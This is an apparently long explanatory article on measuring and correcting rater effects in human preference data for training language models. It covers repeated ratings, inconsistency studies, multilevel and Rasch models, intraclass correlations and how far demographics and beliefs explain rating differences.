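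Averaged over the 50 states and the District of Columbia, the uncorrected variance of a state's average was 2.06 times what it would be if the answers were unrelated. The usual correction, which controls for the same four facts in the regression, reduced this to 1.85. Anchoring reduced it to 1.51, removing about half of the apparent inflation. Anchoring lowered the estimate in 45 of the 51 places, and the usual correction lowered it in 31. The highest uncorrected figure for any state was 8.45, so the tenfold inflation mentioned in the previous section is not typical for this question.

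The lower estimate may not be more accurate, because nobody knows the real interviewer effects in this survey and the evidence that anchoring moves estimates in the right direction comes from simulations. The method assumes that interviewers don't influence the anchoring variables and that these variables are strongly related to the answer of interest. Even age might violate the first assumption if people understate it to an interviewer they like. Elliott and colleagues also warn that anchoring is "not a replacement for true interpenetration", because it can correct only for recorded differences.

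The method could carry over to ratings. An anchor would have to be a fact about the item that predicts the rater's judgement well but that the judgement cannot change. For programming questions, it could be the share of automatic tests that the code passes. For general questions, it could be the average score from a separate panel, or a prediction from a reward model trained without that rater's scores. An answer's length alone would probably predict too little. In PRISM, an anchor would be safer for opening turns than for later ones, because participants' own scores helped select the later answers. The method would be harder to apply to choices between two answers, because Elliott and colleagues built it for roughly bell-shaped measurements and leave yes-or-no outcomes to future work.

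### Asking the same rater twice

Randomly assigning items to raters can show that one rater, Joel, differs from the others on average. But if he alone dislikes a particular answer, he has to rate it again before we can tell whether he consistently objects to it or made an error the first time.

When a rater scores the same items twice, half the average squared difference between the first and second scores estimates the variance of temporary error. The remaining disagreement on single items is more likely to be stable. For choices between two answers, the corresponding measure is the share of repeated pairs on which the rater chooses the same answer both times. This share was 68% in the small three-day study described earlier.

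In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues recommend repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items in between and in a different session where possible. They estimate that measuring one rater's consistency reliably takes 15 to 20 repeats, or roughly 190 to 400 items at those rates. The median Community Alignment rater made 67 comparisons, enough for only three to five repeats. With so few per rater, repeats can measure the consistency of the whole pool but not of each person.

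Each judgement also needs a record of its time, its session and its position within the session. Raters learn, tire and lose patience. If they all see the items in the same order, a decline in their work after the second hour looks like a fault in the later answers. Giving each rater a different random order prevents this, and the time stamps then show whether a rater's judgements have drifted.

### How inconsistent raters are

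Ghafouri and colleagues searched two existing datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms, for cases where one person had scored two very similar prompts, or answers to them. They counted a gap of 15 points or more out of 100 as inconsistent, and found such gaps in 136 of 683 cases in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%).

The PRISM inconsistency rate of 20%, based on 683 pairs, is doubtful. It is hard to reconcile with a robustness check in the same paper, which used the same similarity threshold but found 43,933 pairs and a rate of 55%. Also, in 70 of the 136 inconsistent cases, the prompts were identical but the answers were not, so the rater may have had a good reason to score them differently. Only 44 cases had the same prompt, answer and model.

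The gaps in those 44 cases were still large, averaging 35 points. One person scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues judged 25 of the cases to be "non-attitudes", where the person had no real preference about such content. They attributed another 14 to preferences made up on the spot, four to mistakes such as not reading the answer, and one to a real but unsettled opinion. They based these labels on their own reading of the content. They considered greetings unlikely to inspire preferences, so their finding that all the inconsistent scores for such exchanges were non-attitudes partly follows from that assumption. The 44 cases also can't show how common such inconsistency is, because they were chosen for being inconsistent.

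In PluriHarms, nobody rated the same prompt twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues used seven pairs of similar prompts, three of which they considered equivalent in meaning. On those three, 16.7% of the paired scores differed by more than 30 points. In the most extreme case, one person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a reactor's safety systems and 0 to a rewording of it. But the average scores for these two versions also differed, by 15 points. That looks like a shared reaction to the wording, perhaps because one version mentions ignoring alarms. A rater who scores the two versions differently may therefore be responding to the same difference in wording as other raters.

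The paper's best-known result is that filtering out the most inconsistent raters changes the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues had three language models sort the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as child harm or privacy. For each rater, they compared the spread of scores within a theme, as a ratio, with the spread in random groups of prompts rated by the same person. A ratio near 1 means the theme made no difference to how much the scores varied. They then split the raters at the median ratio, repeatedly drew five raters at a time, and called a prompt harmful if most of the five scored it above 50.

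The paper's appendix reports that drawing only from the more consistent half of raters, instead of from all of them, changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%). Drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11 (7.3%). The 18.6% seems to be the sum of these two figures. Filtering out inconsistent raters would therefore flip about one verdict in nine, rather than almost one in five. Some of those flips would happen by chance with any five people, especially because Li and colleagues aimed to draw 64% of the prompts from the middle three of 11 levels of harm. Splitting the raters into random halves would show how many flips chance alone produces.

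The ratio may reflect how strict a rater is rather than how inconsistent. Prompts on the same theme were meant to range from innocent to dangerous, so a careful rater ought to give them a range of scores, while someone who scores everything about child harm at 95 will look consistent. The more "consistent" half of raters scored harm 13 points higher on average, and the correlation between the ratio and the average score was −0.65. Ghafouri and colleagues take this to mean that inconsistent raters are too permissive. It could equally mean that strict raters get low ratios, in which case the flipped verdicts would be an effect of severity.

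Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic and psychological traits barely predicted the ratio they used to measure inconsistency. In their model, topics accounted for about half of the variance that those traits left unexplained, and stable differences between raters accounted for about a ninth. By this measure, inconsistency depends more on the topic than on the person, which is a reason to spread repeated items across topics. They leave open whether filtering out or down-weighting inconsistent raters would improve a reward model.

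### Could a rater's state matter?

A rater's preferences might also drift in one direction during the work. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that people under prolonged strain, such as from reading about abuse or suicide, may come to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort and validation over answers that move on to advice. Raters with the same employer, schedule and distressing material could drift together, so their errors would not cancel out.

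They present this as a hypothesis and have no data on raters. The evidence of strain comes mostly from content moderation and safety labelling, and it is unknown whether strain affects how raters choose between answers. Their arithmetic shows why a small shift could still matter. If a fifth of judgements come from strained raters, and strain makes those raters 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting answer, overall support for it rises from 50% to 53%. A fully optimised model with $\tau = 0.1$ would then give that answer about 77% of the time, by the formula in the first section.

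To test the idea, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose using time stamps, session lengths, the gaps between judgements and the share of distressing prompts a rater has recently seen. Their hypothesis would gain support if preferences drifted with exposure even after accounting for topic, model version and changes in the instructions, and lose support if they did not. Routing distressing prompts to particular raters would spoil the test, because those raters would also be judging different answers. A developer could avoid this by randomly varying when distressing items appear and then giving everyone the same neutral pairs.

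### Wording and order

The form that raters fill in can shift everyone's answers, as the tweet experiment in the previous section showed. For that experiment, reported in *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 917 people in the United States to the five versions of the form. Every version covered the same 3,000 tweets, with three judgements per tweet.

Kern and colleagues compared five versions of a tweet-labeling task. One version asked about hate speech and offensive language on the same screen, and it produced the fewest positive labels for both. Two versions put the questions on separate screens for each tweet, in opposite orders. In the last two, raters answered one question for all their tweets before starting again with the other. In these, raters marked 59.0% of tweets as offensive when that question came first and 54.4% when it came second.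 For hate speech, the figures were 33.5% and 31.8%. Kern and colleagues suggest fatigue as a possible reason why models had more trouble predicting offensive-language labels from the second pass.

They also trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, on the labels from each version. They measured agreement between the resulting models with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when agreement is perfect and 0 when it is no better than chance. For offensive language, the models trained on the four multi-screen versions agreed with one another at 0.86 to 0.90, but the model trained on the single-screen version agreed with them at 0.68 to 0.75, so the layout of the form had affected what the models learnt. Hate speech showed no such clear split, and models did no better on test labels from their own version of the form than on labels from the others. These classifiers predate today's chatbots,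 and choices between two answers may be more or less sensitive to layout.

Kern and colleagues could see these effects because they assigned the forms to people at random. If a company changes its rating screen and hires new raters in the same month, it can't later separate the effects of the two changes.

### A worked plan

Suppose the developer has 100 raters who will each make 1,000 comparisons over four weeks. It could divide each rater's work like this:

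| Part | Comparisons per rater | Who else judges the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Common block | 60 | Everyone |
| Random subset | 200 | Three other raters, drawn at random |
| Repeats | 50 | The same rater, again |
| Ordinary production | 690 | Nobody |

This covers 74,060 different pairs, compared with 100,000 if no two raters judged the same pair. The developer draws the common block and the random subset from the whole pool before any routing, and makes sure that the two answers in a pair often differ in length, warmth and any other features it wants to study. Each rater sees these pairs in a separate random order, mixed in with ordinary work, and the answer shown on the left is chosen at random.

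Raters judge some pairs from the common block and the random subset a second time, at least several days after the first judgement. Half of these repeats show the two answers with their sides swapped. Inconsistency between the two judgements of an unswapped pair measures temporary error, and any extra inconsistency on the swapped pairs suggests that raters tend to favour one side.

Raters should not be able to skip the random items, because they would then be choosing their own tasks again. If some skips are unavoidable, for instance because an item is too upsetting, the developer should record them. For each judgement, the developer should also log a rater code, the start and finish times, the session, the item's position in the session, the versions of the form and the instructions, and the reason the rater was assigned that item. The developer should give any new form to a random share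 of the raters first.

Each person then has 260 first judgements on random pairs. If raters in general choose the longer answer half the time, one person's share would usually fall between 44% and 56% by chance. Someone who chose it 65% of the time would stand out, and routing could not explain the difference because the pairs were random. Before training, the developer should set the common block aside or reduce its weight, because its 60 pairs would otherwise make up 6% of the training data.

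Where raters work in different languages, the developer should run the plan separately within each language and have bilingual raters judge items in both. Specialist questions should also be assigned at random, but only among people qualified to answer them. A company that can't spare so many comparisons could drop the random subset and keep the common block and the repeats, which make up 11% of the work. With only 60 random pairs per person, chance could then put someone's share of longer answers anywhere from 37% to 63%, so only very strong individual tastes would be detectable.

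## Fitting a model that sizes the rater effect

Random assignment makes raters comparable, but the differences between them are still partly due to chance. In the plan at the end of the previous section, where each rater judges 260 random pairs, chance alone would give the raters' shares of longer answers a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. If the observed standard deviation is 8 points, most of it comes from the raters. With only 20 pairs each, chance alone would produce 11 points, and the developer could learn nothing from a spread of 8. A multilevel model makes this kind of correction for raters and items together, and estimates one variance across raters and another across items.

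### A model for scores

For scores, the simplest multilevel model is the equation from the first section without taste:

$$s_{ij} = \mu + q_i + a_j + e_{ij}$$

The average score $\mu$ is now separate, so $q_i$ is how far answer $i$ lies above or below it in quality. As before, $a_j$ is severity, while $e_{ij}$ covers whatever remains. The model treats answers and raters as random draws from larger populations. Software then finds the variances $\sigma_q^2$, $\sigma_a^2$ and $\sigma_e^2$ that make the recorded scores most probable, and the rater ICC is

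$$\rho = \frac{\sigma_a^2}{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_q^2 + \sigma_e^2}$$

If scores on a ten-point scale have a variance of 4 from answer quality, 1 from rater severity and 3 from everything else, the ICC, which is severity's share of the total variance, is 1/8. The remaining variance combines momentary error with a rater's lasting reaction to a particular answer, and these can be separated only if the same rater scores the same answer more than once.

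Taste adds the term $(b + u_j)f_i$, where $b$ is the average rater's taste for feature $f$. For simplicity, $u_j$ here includes any taste the rater shares with a group.

### Severity cancels in a choice

When one rater compares answers A and B, the choice depends on the difference between two scores:

$$s_{Aj} - s_{Bj} = (q_A - q_B) + (b + u_j)(f_A - f_B) + (e_{Aj} - e_{Bj})$$

Severity, $a_j$, is in both scores and cancels, while taste remains wherever the two answers differ in $f$.

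Raters can also bring a habit that has nothing to do with the text, such as clicking the left-hand answer when unsure. Suppose the developer records, for each pair, whether the rater picked the longer answer. The model becomes

$$\log\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}} = b + u_j + w_i + c_j z_{ij}$$

where $p_{ij}$ is the chance that rater $j$ picks the longer answer in pair $i$. The left side is the log-odds, which is 0 for even odds. The term $w_i$ covers everything else about the pair, $z_{ij}$ is 1 if the longer answer is on the left and −1 if it is on the right, and $c_j$ is the rater's side habit. This version ignores how much longer the longer answer is. A finer one would multiply $b + u_j$ by the difference in length.

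The rater's intercept, $b + u_j$, measures a taste for longer answers only because the outcome is "picked the longer answer". In many preference files the outcome is "picked A", where A is just the answer on the left. Marta, from the first section, picks the longer answer 88% of the time. If it appears on the left in half her pairs, she picks A half the time, and a model of "picked A" gives her an intercept of zero. That intercept measures only whether she favors one side. To measure her taste, the developer has to define A by a property of the answers, so that it is always the longer one, for example, or always the warmer one.

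In lme4, a common package for the programming language R, the model is `longer ~ left + (1 + left | rater) + (1 | pair)`. The first term in brackets lets the taste and the side habit vary between raters, and the second lets the difficulty vary between pairs. If only one rater judged each pair, variation between pairs can't be distinguished from ordinary randomness, so the last term has to be left out.

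### An ICC for choices

The equation for choices has no remainder, because the randomness is in the probability itself. To calculate an ICC, statisticians imagine that a rater has a hidden leaning on each pair, equal to the right side of the equation plus a random disturbance, and picks the longer answer when the total is above zero. This reproduces the model's probabilities if the disturbance follows a logistic distribution, which has a variance of $\pi^2/3$, or about 3.29. Leaving side habits out, the ICC is

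$$\rho = \frac{\sigma_u^2}{\sigma_u^2 + \sigma_w^2 + \pi^2/3}$$

With a rater variance of 0.25 and an item variance of 0.8, it comes to 0.25 / 4.34, or about 0.06.

A variance of 0.25 between raters is a standard deviation of 0.5 in log-odds. On a pair that splits the pool evenly, 95% of raters would have a chance of between 27% and 73% of picking the longer answer. These differences are large, but they make up a small share of the total variance because individual choices are so unpredictable.

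The 0.06 describes hidden leanings. The same spread gives an ICC of about 0.04 for the recorded choices, and the design effect formula should use this lower value. With 1,000 comparisons per rater, the design effect would be about 40.

### How precisely can anyone know the average taste?

Suppose each of $J$ raters makes $m$ comparisons, and the developer estimates a taste for each rater separately. Rater $j$'s estimate is $b + u_j$ plus an error whose variance is $v/m$. When choices are close to even, $v$ is about 4. Averaging over independent raters divides both variances by $J$:

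$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat b) = \frac{\sigma_u^2}{J} + \frac{v}{Jm}$$

As with the design effect, more comparisons shrink only the part that contains $m$, and the first term shrinks only with more raters.

With a taste variance of 0.25 and 100 raters making 1,000 comparisons each, the standard error is 0.0504. Collecting ten times as many comparisons from the same raters would reduce it to 0.0500. Spreading the original 100,000 comparisons over 1,000 raters would reduce it to 0.017.

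If some raters do much more work than others and every comparison counts equally, the taste variance is divided by the effective number of raters, which is one divided by the sum of squared workload shares. When 20 of 100 raters do 80% of the work, that number is 31. If everyone judges the same $I$ pairs, the pairs are also a sample and add roughly $\sigma_w^2/I$ to the variance.

### Seven readers and sixty pairs of stories

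*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) reports the variances needed to try this on real choices. Seven students of English and psychology compared 60 pairs of short stories. In each pair, one story came from a model trained to reason before it answers and the other from a model without that training. Twenty pairs matched DeepSeek-R1 against DeepSeek-V3, and 40 matched GPT-5 against GPT-4o, with 20 at each of two levels of reasoning effort for GPT-5. Every student judged every pair on six questions, one about overall preference and five about qualities such as empathy and engagement.

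The researchers fitted a logistic model with intercepts for students and for pairs to each of the 18 combinations of matchup and question. They coded each choice by whether it favoured the reasoning model, so a student's intercept measures their leaning towards that model's way of writing.

The variance between students exceeded the variance between pairs in 12 of the 18 combinations. The researchers conclude that who reads a pair matters more than which pair it is. But in six of those 12, the model estimated the variance between pairs at exactly zero, which easily happens with 20 pairs. In the 12 combinations without a zero estimate, students and pairs each had the larger variance six times, so a safer reading is that the two mattered about equally.

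The students differed by more than chance would explain. One preferred the reasoning model in 37% of pairs and another in 80%. If all seven had tended to prefer it at the average rate of 55%, most of their results would have fallen between about 43% and 68%.

GPT-5 at its default effort won 60% of the overall choices against GPT-4o. The estimated variance between students was 0.49, so seven students contribute 0.49 / 7, or 0.070, to the variance of the average leaning. The 140 choices contribute about 0.030. The resulting 95% interval is roughly 45% to 74%, close to the 43% to 78% that the researchers got with a more exact method. Leaving out the differences between students would narrow the interval to between 52% and 68%, and GPT-5 would look like a clear winner. Even with unlimited stories, the interval for these seven students would still include 50%, running from 47% to 72%.

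The researchers argue that the disagreement reflects coherent tastes. For six of the seven students, the overall choice agreed well with the answer to at least one of the more specific questions. But the students answered all six questions on the same screen, and a student who already had a favourite may have picked it for every question. Nobody judged a pair twice, so the data cannot show which choices the students would have repeated.

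A pool of raters with no variance between them can still have very different preferences from the average person. Replacing the students with AI judges removed nearly all of the disagreement but also changed the result. An ensemble of the AI judges preferred the reasoning model in 59 of the 60 pairs, while the students chose it 55% of the time.

### Finding tastes without naming them first

Coding by substance requires someone to choose which features to test, and obvious ones, such as length, may not be those on which raters differ most. In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) used software to propose the features. They turned each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, subtracted one answer's list from the other's, and trained a small neural network to describe each difference using a few of 32 features. One language model put each feature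 into words, such as "uses emojis", and another tested that description on new pairs of answers. The researchers then used logistic regression to estimate how each feature affected people's choices, holding length constant.

Across seven datasets, these features captured on average about two thirds of a trained reward model's advantage over guessing. Some preferences differed sharply between datasets. Users of the comparison site LMArena strongly favoured an informal tone, while in PRISM an informal tone counted against an answer more than any other feature in the comparison. The prompts and answers differed as well as the people, so these differences aren't necessarily a rater effect.

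Community Alignment has rater identifiers, and some of its raters made hundreds of judgements, so Movva and colleagues could fit a separate regression for each of these people. They then estimated how much the true coefficients vary between raters, allowing for the error in each. Raters differed most over prose versus bulleted lists. The average coefficient for prose was −0.37, so people generally preferred lists, but the standard deviation between raters was 0.42, and an estimated 18% preferred prose. The next most divisive features had standard deviations of about 0.22, and the least divisive, whether an answer avoids the subject of food, had one of 0.07. When the researchers split the raters in half and repeated the analysis on each half, the two rankings of features had a correlation of 0.77.

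Knowing these tastes also slightly improved predictions of new choices. Movva and colleagues fitted a common model to the less active raters, then used up to 16 conversations from each more active rater to learn that person's taste for prose. This raised the model's accuracy at ranking choices in the person's remaining conversations by at most 1.1%. Most raters had made too few judgements to estimate their tastes for many features at once.

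A coefficient can also mean something other than its label suggests. Raters in Community Alignment strongly disfavored answers that stressed environmental sustainability, although three quarters of them called themselves centrist or left-leaning. The researchers read the examples and found that in most of them sustainability had nothing to do with the question, such as a request for formal outfit ideas. Raters who differ on this feature may differ only in how much irrelevant content they tolerate.

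### Correcting each rater's use of the scale

Once a developer has estimated the variances, it can also estimate individual raters' habits and correct for them. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, did this for PRISM, where people scored answers from 0 to 100. Raj trained a reward model on the pooled preferences and then fitted a line for each of 1,394 raters, linking the model's prediction $\hat r_i$ to the score the person gave:

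$$s_{ij} = a_j + \lambda_j \hat r_i + e_{ij}$$

The offset $a_j$ is the rater's severity. The slope $\lambda_j$ measures how much the rater stretches or compresses the scale, much like the multiplier on score gaps described in the first section.

A line based on six scores is unreliable, so the method pulls each rater's offset towards the average offset $\bar a$:

$$\hat a_j^{\,\text{new}} = \omega_j\,\hat a_j + (1-\omega_j)\,\bar a, \qquad \omega_j = \frac{\sigma_a^2}{\sigma_a^2 + V_j}$$

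Here $V_j$ is the error variance of the rater's own estimate. The same weighting applies to the slopes. Raj's figures for PRISM are an offset variance of 116 and a residual standard deviation of 23.5 points. With six scores, $V_j$ is about 92 and the weight is 0.56, so a rater whose raw estimate is 20 points below average gets an adjusted estimate of 11 below. With 50 scores, the weight is 0.91 and the adjusted estimate is 18 below. Statisticians call this adjustment shrinkage, and it has been standard in multilevel modelling for decades.

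With one line for all raters, the typical error in predicting a held-out score was 25.5 points. Fitting a separate line for each rater reduced it to 23.7, and shrinkage reduced it to 23.3, an improvement of 8.58% over the common line. Most of the gain came from letting raters differ, but the error was still large. Correcting only the offsets reduced the error by 7.46%, and correcting only the slopes reduced it by 0.74%. When Raj held out whole conversations instead of random scores, the overall gain fell to 5.88%, which suggests that part of the apparent rater effect came from the conversations.

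The method left accuracy at predicting which of two answers a rater would prefer unchanged at 68.34%. Raj shows that it could not have changed, because a line with a positive slope keeps two answers in the same order and the offset cancels, as severity always does in a comparison. The slope does change how confident each prediction is. Measured in a way that takes this confidence into account, the average fit to held-out choices improved by 5.7%, though the fit for the typical pair barely changed. Raj attributes the gain to raters with unusual offsets, but an offset also cancels in the gap between two answers scored by the same person, so the slopes are a likelier cause.

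Raj also tested whether six background traits could replace the individual estimates. Only gender was reliably related to either the offset or the slope, and it explained less than 2% of the variation in offsets.

The correction also worked on PluriHarms, where it reduced error by 9.66%. All the raters scored the same prompts, so differences in what people asked can't explain the offsets. The correction failed on MultiPref, where the gain was 0.5%. A formula that had predicted the gain to within 0.2 points on four datasets predicted 18% for MultiPref. MultiPref records graded preferences on a five-point scale, which fit poorly with a model built for roughly bell-shaped scores. In another test, on HelpSteer2, the error more than doubled with two reward models, one built on Llama 3 and the other on the similar Yi 1.5. That test used five quality ratings, such as coherence and verbosity, as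 stand-ins for raters, so it is better evidence about the method's robustness than about people.

Shrinkage did worse than a single common line when there were around three scores per rater, and needed five to do better. In the main PRISM analysis, the correction helped 71.9% of raters and made predictions worse for the other 28.1%. Shrinkage moves everyone towards the middle, which is a mistake for raters whose habits really are extreme. It moves raters with few scores furthest, so if they come disproportionately from small or under-represented groups, the errors will fall mostly on those raters. Raj recommends checking for this wherever extreme views matter.

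### Rasch models and generalizability theory

Exam boards have had to deal with strict and lenient markers for a long time, and one of their standard tools is the many-facet Rasch model. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, use it for hate speech, where people answer several questions about each comment on a graded scale. Adapted to the notation here, the model is

$$\log\frac{P(s_{ijd}=k)}{P(s_{ijd}=k-1)} = q_i - \delta_d - \alpha_j - t_k$$

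The left side is the log-odds that rater $j$ gives comment $i$ the grade $k$ on question $d$ rather than the grade below. These odds rise with the comment's hatefulness $q_i$ and fall with the question's difficulty $\delta_d$, the rater's severity $\alpha_j$ and the height $t_k$ of the step between the two grades. All four are on the same scale, so a difference in severity between two raters changes the log-odds by as much as an equal difference in hatefulness between two comments.

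Sachdeva and Boudol placed nine AI models on a scale that earlier researchers had built from the answers of 11,143 people. All nine had a lower severity than the median person, so they called comments hateful more readily. The researchers then added a term for each combination of rater and question, which is the closest thing in a Rasch model to rater-specific taste. They found that the models applied the general label of hate speech especially readily, but mostly said that a comment dehumanised people or called for violence less readily than their overall severity predicted.

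The choice between a Rasch model and a multilevel model depends partly on what the developer wants to know. A Rasch analyst keeps the model fixed and treats misfit as a sign that something is wrong with a question or a rater, whereas someone fitting a multilevel model is more likely to add a term for whatever caused the misfit. A Rasch model is better at exposing a faulty scale. On the questions about violence and genocide, for instance, the AI raters' steps between grades came out in the wrong order, even though they agreed well with one another about violence. A multilevel model directly estimates the variance between raters, which the ICC and the formula for average taste require.

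Removing severity can still leave a lot of disagreement. In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) fitted separate Rasch models to eight human and 17 AI raters of 1,600 news summaries, then measured how far the scores were from the models' predictions. The two groups agreed moderately on which summaries were good (correlation 0.37) but barely on which judgements were hard to predict (0.15). AI raters were least predictable when judging whether a summary matched its source, and human raters when judging whether it was coherent. These differences would remain after correcting both groups for severity.

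Generalizability theory uses the same variances to work out how reliable scores would be under a different design. If $n_r$ raters each score an answer on $n_o$ occasions, the error variance of their average is

$$\frac{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_{qa}^2}{n_r} + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{n_r\,n_o}$$

where $\sigma_{qa}^2$ is the variance of raters' lasting reactions to particular answers, and $\sigma_e^2$ now covers passing error alone. Take the severity variance of 1 from the earlier example and split the remainder of 3 equally between lasting reactions and passing error. A single score then has an error variance of 4. Ten scores from the same rater bring it down to 2.65, and one score each from four raters brings it down to 1.

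*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) applied the theory to 12 AI raters that each marked 977 Brazilian student essays three times. Differences in severity made up 16.7% of the total variance, second only to differences between the essays. On a scale of 0 to 1,000, the strictest and most lenient models were 219 points apart on average. Their correlations with human marks were still almost the same, between 0.47 and 0.56, because a constant difference in marks doesn't affect correlation. Averaging two marks from the same model made the result highly repeatable but not accurate. Marks also differed by up to 133 points between old and new versions of a model, so an AI rater's severity has to be measured again after every update.

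### What share lies between raters?

The published variances allow rough estimates of the rater ICC:

| Judgements | What differs between raters | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|
| Story pairs, overall preference | Leaning towards the reasoning model | 0.06, 0.13 and 0.15 in the three matchups |
| Community Alignment, English only | Taste for prose over lists | 0.05 |
| Community Alignment, English only | Next most divisive taste | 0.01 |
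| PRISM scores | Severity | 0.11 to 0.21 |

The figures for Community Alignment leave out variation between pairs, so they are slightly too high. For PRISM, the share is a fraction of the variance that the reward model can't predict. The top of the range comes from comparing the offset variance with the residual variance around the common line. The bottom is the drop in squared error when Raj held out whole conversations.

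All of these figures except the one for the second taste are well above the typical interviewer ICC of under 0.02, though most fall within the range that survey researchers have published. The PRISM figure is the largest, but it measures severity, which has no effect when raters choose between answers. The relevant figures for training on comparisons are those for stories and Community Alignment.

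None of these researchers reports a rater ICC for ordinary chatbot answers, so the values in the table are calculated from their results. The researchers who studied stories do report ICCs, including one of 0.08 for a single reader, but that is the share of variance between pairs, which shows how far one reader's choice reflects a shared verdict. Their design was good because every rater judged every pair, but they had only seven raters, all students, and one kind of writing. The larger datasets cover ordinary questions, but their raters were not randomly assigned to what they judged.

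### Where the analysis goes wrong

A variance can't be negative, so the software returns zero when raters or pairs happen to differ a little less than chance would predict, even if there is real variation among them. If a developer drops the rater term because its estimated variance is zero, the model's other intervals will be too narrow. It is safer to report an interval for the variance, or to simulate data with a plausible variance, such as 0.25, and count how often the model still returns zero.

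Nonzero estimates can also be imprecise when there are few raters. Even if the seven students' leanings were known perfectly, an estimated variance of 0.49 would be compatible with a true value from 0.20 to 2.4. With 100 raters, the range would be 0.38 to 0.66.

Having few judgements per rater causes a different problem. If each rater is fitted separately, someone who picked the prose answer in all three of their pairs gets an infinitely strong estimated preference for prose. Fitting all the raters in one model avoids this by pulling such estimates towards the average. Separate fits usually require excluding people with little data. To check their estimates for Community Alignment, Movva and colleagues used only raters with at least 200 judgements, about three times the dataset's median. People who rate that much may be faster than other raters, or more fixed in their habits.

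A model can't make up for a lack of random assignment. Raters in Community Alignment, like those in PRISM, started their own conversations, and someone who mostly asks for help with emails has a good reason to prefer prose. The estimated rater effect will then include a preference that comes from the topic. Adding a term for topic helps where raters' topics overlap, but not where only one rater asked about a topic.

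## How much demographics and beliefs explain

Raj looked for links between raters' backgrounds and their severity in PRISM and found one only for gender, which explained less than 2% of the variation between raters. Researchers studying other ratings have concluded that race, age or politics matters a great deal. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because researchers can test whether groups differ on average or measure how much of the variation between raters group membership explains. The same data can show a clear difference in averages even when group membership explains almost none of the variation.

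### A clear difference that explains little

Suppose half the raters are women, and women score answers higher than men by 0.3 of the standard deviation within each group. If $p$ is the proportion of raters in one group and $d$ is the gap in standard deviations, group membership explains this share of the variance between raters:

$$\frac{p(1-p)\,d^2}{1+p(1-p)\,d^2}$$

With $p = 0.5$ and $d = 0.3$, the share is 2.2%. The groups overlap so much that a randomly chosen woman would be more generous than a randomly chosen man only 58% of the time. Even a gap of a full standard deviation would raise the share to only 20%.

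The 2.2% is a share of the variance between raters, which may be a small part of the variance in single scores. With a rater ICC of 0.10, gender would explain about 0.2% of the variance in scores. Researchers report both kinds of share, so two studies can publish figures that differ tenfold for the same gap between groups.

A gap between two groups' average scores can bias a dataset even if it explains little of the variation between raters. If a developer hired only women to stand in for a population that is half men, the average score would be 0.15 standard deviations too high. With 1,000 raters, differences between individuals would typically move the average by only 0.03. The average gap therefore matters when deciding whom to hire, even if it explains too little variance to predict what one rater will do.

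### Beliefs about the thing being rated

*Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) asked 641 people in the United States how offensive and how racist they found 15 short posts. Five posts expressed prejudice against Black people, five used African American English, and five contained swearing. Participants then answered questions about their politics, their background and seven attitudes, such as whether they thought hate speech does harm.

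For the prejudiced posts, raters' attitudes predicted their offensiveness ratings far better than their race or gender did. The last column gives the share of variance in raters' average ratings that each predictor explains, calculated from the published effect sizes.

| Trait | Link with offensiveness ratings | Share explained |
|---|---|---|
| Racist beliefs | Correlation −0.51 | 26% |
| Belief that hate speech does harm | Correlation 0.45 | 20% |
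| Support for unrestricted offensive speech | Correlation −0.39 | 16% |
| Conservative politics | Correlation −0.37 | 14% |
| Gender | Women higher by 0.32 standard deviations | 2.5% |
| Race | Black raters higher by 0.30 standard deviations | 1% |

Black participants' average rating was 3.85 out of 5, compared with 3.59 for White participants. This gap is similar to the one for gender, but race explains less of the variation in ratings because only 13% of the participants were Black.

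The link between racist beliefs and ratings is strong partly because the questionnaire and the posts overlap in content. The questionnaire measured denial of racial inequality, and one of the posts claimed that anti-Black racism isn't a big deal. People rarely find a statement offensive if they agree with it. The raters also answered the attitude questions after rating the posts, so the rating task may have affected their answers. These are good reasons not to say that the beliefs caused the ratings, but the beliefs are still just as useful for predicting the ratings.

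The pattern was much weaker for the other posts. Racist beliefs had a correlation of only 0.09 with rating posts in African American English as racist, and Black and White participants did not clearly differ in how they rated those posts. For posts with swearing, the best predictor was attachment to traditional values, with a correlation of 0.25, which explains about 6% of the variation in ratings.

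In a second study, 173 people rated 571 posts, with six ratings per post and one question per attitude. People with stronger racist beliefs again found prejudiced posts less offensive. They also tended to find posts in African American English more offensive, though this result narrowly missed statistical significance. Sap and colleagues then compared the ratings with scores from Perspective, a widely used toxicity detector. On prejudiced posts, its scores correlated at 0.29 with the racism ratings of people high in racist beliefs and at 0.17 with those of people low in them. That difference also narrowly missed significance, and it cannot show whose labels produced the detector's behaviour.

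### Why the published shares are often small

*Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations* (Hu and Collier, 2024) calculates how much of the variance in ten sets of ratings is explained by the raters' recorded traits. For comparison, it does the same for votes in the 2012 US presidential election. The table shows the results for the votes and seven of the ten sets.

| Judgement | Traits recorded | Share of total variance |
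|---|---|---|
| Vote for president | Demographics, attitudes, behaviour | 72% |
| Toxicity of social media comments | Demographics, attitudes, behaviour | 10.6% |
| Social acceptability of actions | Demographics | 9.7% |
| Irony | Demographics | 9.1% |
| Toxicity, from the second study by Sap and colleagues | Demographics, attitudes | 4.5% |
| Offensiveness of Reddit comments | Demographics | 2.9% |
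| Politeness of emails | Demographics | 1.4% |
| Social acceptability, volunteers in 87 countries | Few demographics | 0.5% |

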